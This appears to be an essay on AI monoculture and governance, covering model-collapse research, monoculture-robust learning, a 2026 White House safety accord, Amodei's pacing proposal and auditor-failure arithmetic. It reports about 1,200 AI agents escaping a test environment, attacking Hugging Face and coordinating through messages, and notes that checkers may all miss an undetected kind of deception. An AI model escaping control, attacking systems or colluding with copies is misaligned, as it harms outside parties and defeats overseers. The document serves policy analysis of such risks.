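AI models now write much of the text that later models learn from. A model trained repeatedly on its own output tends to get worse, which researchers call model collapse. In a December 2025 paper, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested whether a group of models would resist collapse better than a single model.

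Hodel and West divided about 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. Each copy trained on its part, then wrote continuations of the passages in it. They pooled and shuffled these continuations, divided them equally among the copies, and trained each copy on its new share. They repeated this cycle for ten rounds. Because all the models in a group had equal shares, the group's Hill-Shannon number was the number of models.

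After each round, the researchers measured the models' perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between when it predicts the next one, so lower is better. The single model did best for the first two or three rounds but then deteriorated quickly. The group of 16 began badly and improved. Averaged over the ten rounds, the group of four did best in both model families they tried.

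Adding models did not always help, because the models had to share a fixed amount of data. With four models, each began with 200,000 tokens of real text, but with 16, each had only 50,000. The group of 16 started out worse, and its later improvement did not make up for this within ten rounds. The best number of models rose as the rounds went on and as the models got larger. When the models were nearly three times as large, 16 did best over the ten rounds. That was the largest number tested, so more might have done better still.

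Hodel and West think diversity helped in two ways. A model learns little from its own text, but another model's text may contain something new to it. Also, once text quality has fallen, a model that trains on less of that text is damaged less. This second benefit comes from smaller training sets rather than diversity, but the researchers' further tests suggest it cannot explain the whole result.

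This doesn't mean that four is the right number of AI companies. A new company usually brings its own money and computers instead of taking a share of its rivals', and it may train on much the same web pages. When Hodel and West expanded the data instead of dividing it, or mixed different model families, the single model's early advantage could disappear. They also measured a gradual loss of quality, so their experiment doesn't cover the case where one model causes a catastrophe.

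Most of the policy proposals aim to keep models varied without adding frontier developers. Companies would disclose more about how they train their models, and someone would track how similar the models are becoming, as an early warning. Governments could then subsidise specialised models that learn from less common data, much as the United States exempts credit unions from some taxes, partly to keep its financial system varied.

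### Several models from one dataset

A developer that wants several different models may have only one dataset. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether the developer can still train models that rarely all make the same mistake. They study models that make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan.

A model can get a case wrong because its training data were misleading about that case, or because of random choices made during training. Retraining on the same data with new random choices can correct only the second kind of mistake.

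The solution relies on an unusually stable training method. If the random choices stay the same, the method nearly always gives the same answer about a case, even when it learns from a different sample of data. This stability produces variety because, if changing the sample hardly matters, most mistakes must come from the random choices, which are made anew for each model.

Let *q* be the chance that one model gets a particular case wrong, which must be below one half, and let *ρ* be the chance that its answer changes when the sample does. With a probability of at least 1 − √*ρ*, the developer's dataset is a good one, and the chance that all *k* models get the case wrong is then at most

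(2*q* + √*ρ*)ᵏ

If *q* is 5% and *ρ* is 1%, at least 90% of datasets are good. With a good dataset, five models all fail together at most 0.03% of the time.

The main limit of retraining is that it cannot supply information missing from the data. Suppose one in 1,000 loan applicants belongs to a group whose members repay reliably but look risky by the usual signs. A dataset of 1,000 past applicants has a 37% chance of including none of them. Every model trained on it may then reject everyone in the group, however many models there are. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 applicants. Cohen and colleagues prove that no training method can, in general, avoid this need for more data, and warn that running many models gives "false security" unless the data are independent.

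A developer with enough data can train each model on a separate part of it, which makes their mistakes independent. For only a few models, this usually needs less data than the stable method. Even when the total amount of data is fixed, two models trained on separate halves may fail together less often than two copies of one model trained on all of it.

AI checkers have the same problem with missing data, although the proof does not cover language models. If no company's training data contain examples of a certain kind of deception, checkers from five companies may all miss it.

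### The White House accord

Common rules can make separate developers more equally careful without making their systems alike. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company promises four layers of protection:

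- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, and that stop them hacking other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the others' reports and sees that problems are fixed

This looks like an all-must-fail system, in which a dangerous fault escapes only if four layers miss it. The layers protect well against a company that neglects its safeguards, but much less well against one that has the wrong safeguards, because the internal team and the outside auditor have to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". If nobody designed the controls to detect some danger, they can work as intended and every later layer can approve them.

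The accord has no penalties and, as Gan notes, doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and no Chinese developer is a party to the accord. If one careless developer is enough to cause a catastrophe, better behaviour by the six signatories may not help much.

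### Pacing the frontier

Just over two weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had asked for stronger measures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI companies must slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work can keep up. In 2023, he thought a slowdown made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

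He gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI has begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the second is that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026. Hundreds of them attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. About 95% of the agents ran the same unreleased model. This fits Hubinger's worry that nearly identical systems would coordinate easily, although we can't tell from the incident whether a more varied group would have cooperated less.

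Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of lasting access its employees have, so they could check how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four possible levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a complete pause.

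A second essay, at the end of November, set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI's role in improving itself. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Such a delay sets a company back in a way that publishing a safety framework does not, though in Gan's model one company's restraint achieves far less than a rule that binds every company.

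American competition law is one obstacle to the second step. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that courts could treat an agreement to slow down as a deal between competitors to restrict output or innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the proposals would create such a cartel, with rules that new companies could not afford to follow. Compliance costs could reduce the number of developers, which is a drawback if the main danger is concentrated power but an advantage if the main danger is that another developer will build a misaligned system.

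It would also be hard to tell whether anyone was breaking a speed limit. Satellites could count the missiles that arms treaties restricted, but The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Evaluators inside the company could tell the difference, so the second step depends on the first. A limit that included China would require evaluators there too.

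### One international project

Some people want to go beyond common rules and have a single global project. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, the only institution that would be allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would share the benefits of advanced AI and ban its development everywhere else.

Other plans for international cooperation don't require a merger. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes this as a request for an international effort. It uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a certain level of capability is developed, which governments could do whether there were many projects or one.

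If nobody ran a secret project, a single world project would end the race and leave only one set of weights to protect. But it would also leave no rival able to resist a group that took it over. Forethought's worry about one Western project therefore applies even more strongly to a world project, although a takeover would be harder if many governments controlled the project instead of one.

The members could keep some variety by overseeing the project separately. Suppose five governments must each approve any dangerous step, and each misjudges a harmful step as safe 16% of the time, like the developers in the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse. If their errors are independent, all five will approve a harmful step only about once in 10,000 times. But if each also misjudges a good step as harmful 16% of the time, at least one will block it 58% of the time. With a majority vote, each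 kind of mistake would happen about 3% of the time.

Neither of the two leading countries seemed ready for even a modest version of this in September 2026. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

### When the rule itself is wrong

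A rule that all developers must follow is also a monoculture. If the law requires a test that doesn't detect some danger, every developer can pass it and then fail in the same way.

A shared standard, like any other similarity between developers, makes it more likely that they all fail together and less likely that at least one fails. It is therefore worse than several separate standards of the same quality if the aim is to keep at least one AI service running, but better if any single failure would be a catastrophe.

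A rule can avoid many shared errors by specifying a minimum result and leaving the method open. If it required every company to install the same monitoring program, a fault in that program could disable them all, as CrowdStrike's update did to many Windows computers. If it required only that companies be able to detect hacking by their models, they could do so in different ways. The accord already leaves room for different methods, since it names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Setting the minimum too low does limited harm because companies can still do more, although some will assume that meeting it is enough.

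However, letting the company choose its auditor can defeat the purpose. Suppose there are three auditors, each of which independently misses 20% of dangerous models. If a company needs approval from only one and can keep asking, 49% of dangerous models will be approved. If it needs approval from all three, only 0.8% will be, or about 10% if there is a 50% chance that the auditors all succeed or fail together. But requiring all three also means rejecting more safe models. If each auditor independently rejects 10% of safe models, 27% will be rejected by at least one.

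A speed limit on AI development has to leave companies less choice, because they would race again if each chose its own speed. If the limit is too strict, everyone waits longer for new medicines, and people live for longer with AI systems that are already dangerous. But governments can raise the limit once they see the mistake. They might get no chance to correct one that was far too loose, which favours starting with a strict limit and reviewing it often.

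Outsiders can help find mistakes in a rule only if they can read it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent to Trump three weeks before the accord, asked the government to publish its confidential, voluntary framework for reviewing frontier AI systems.
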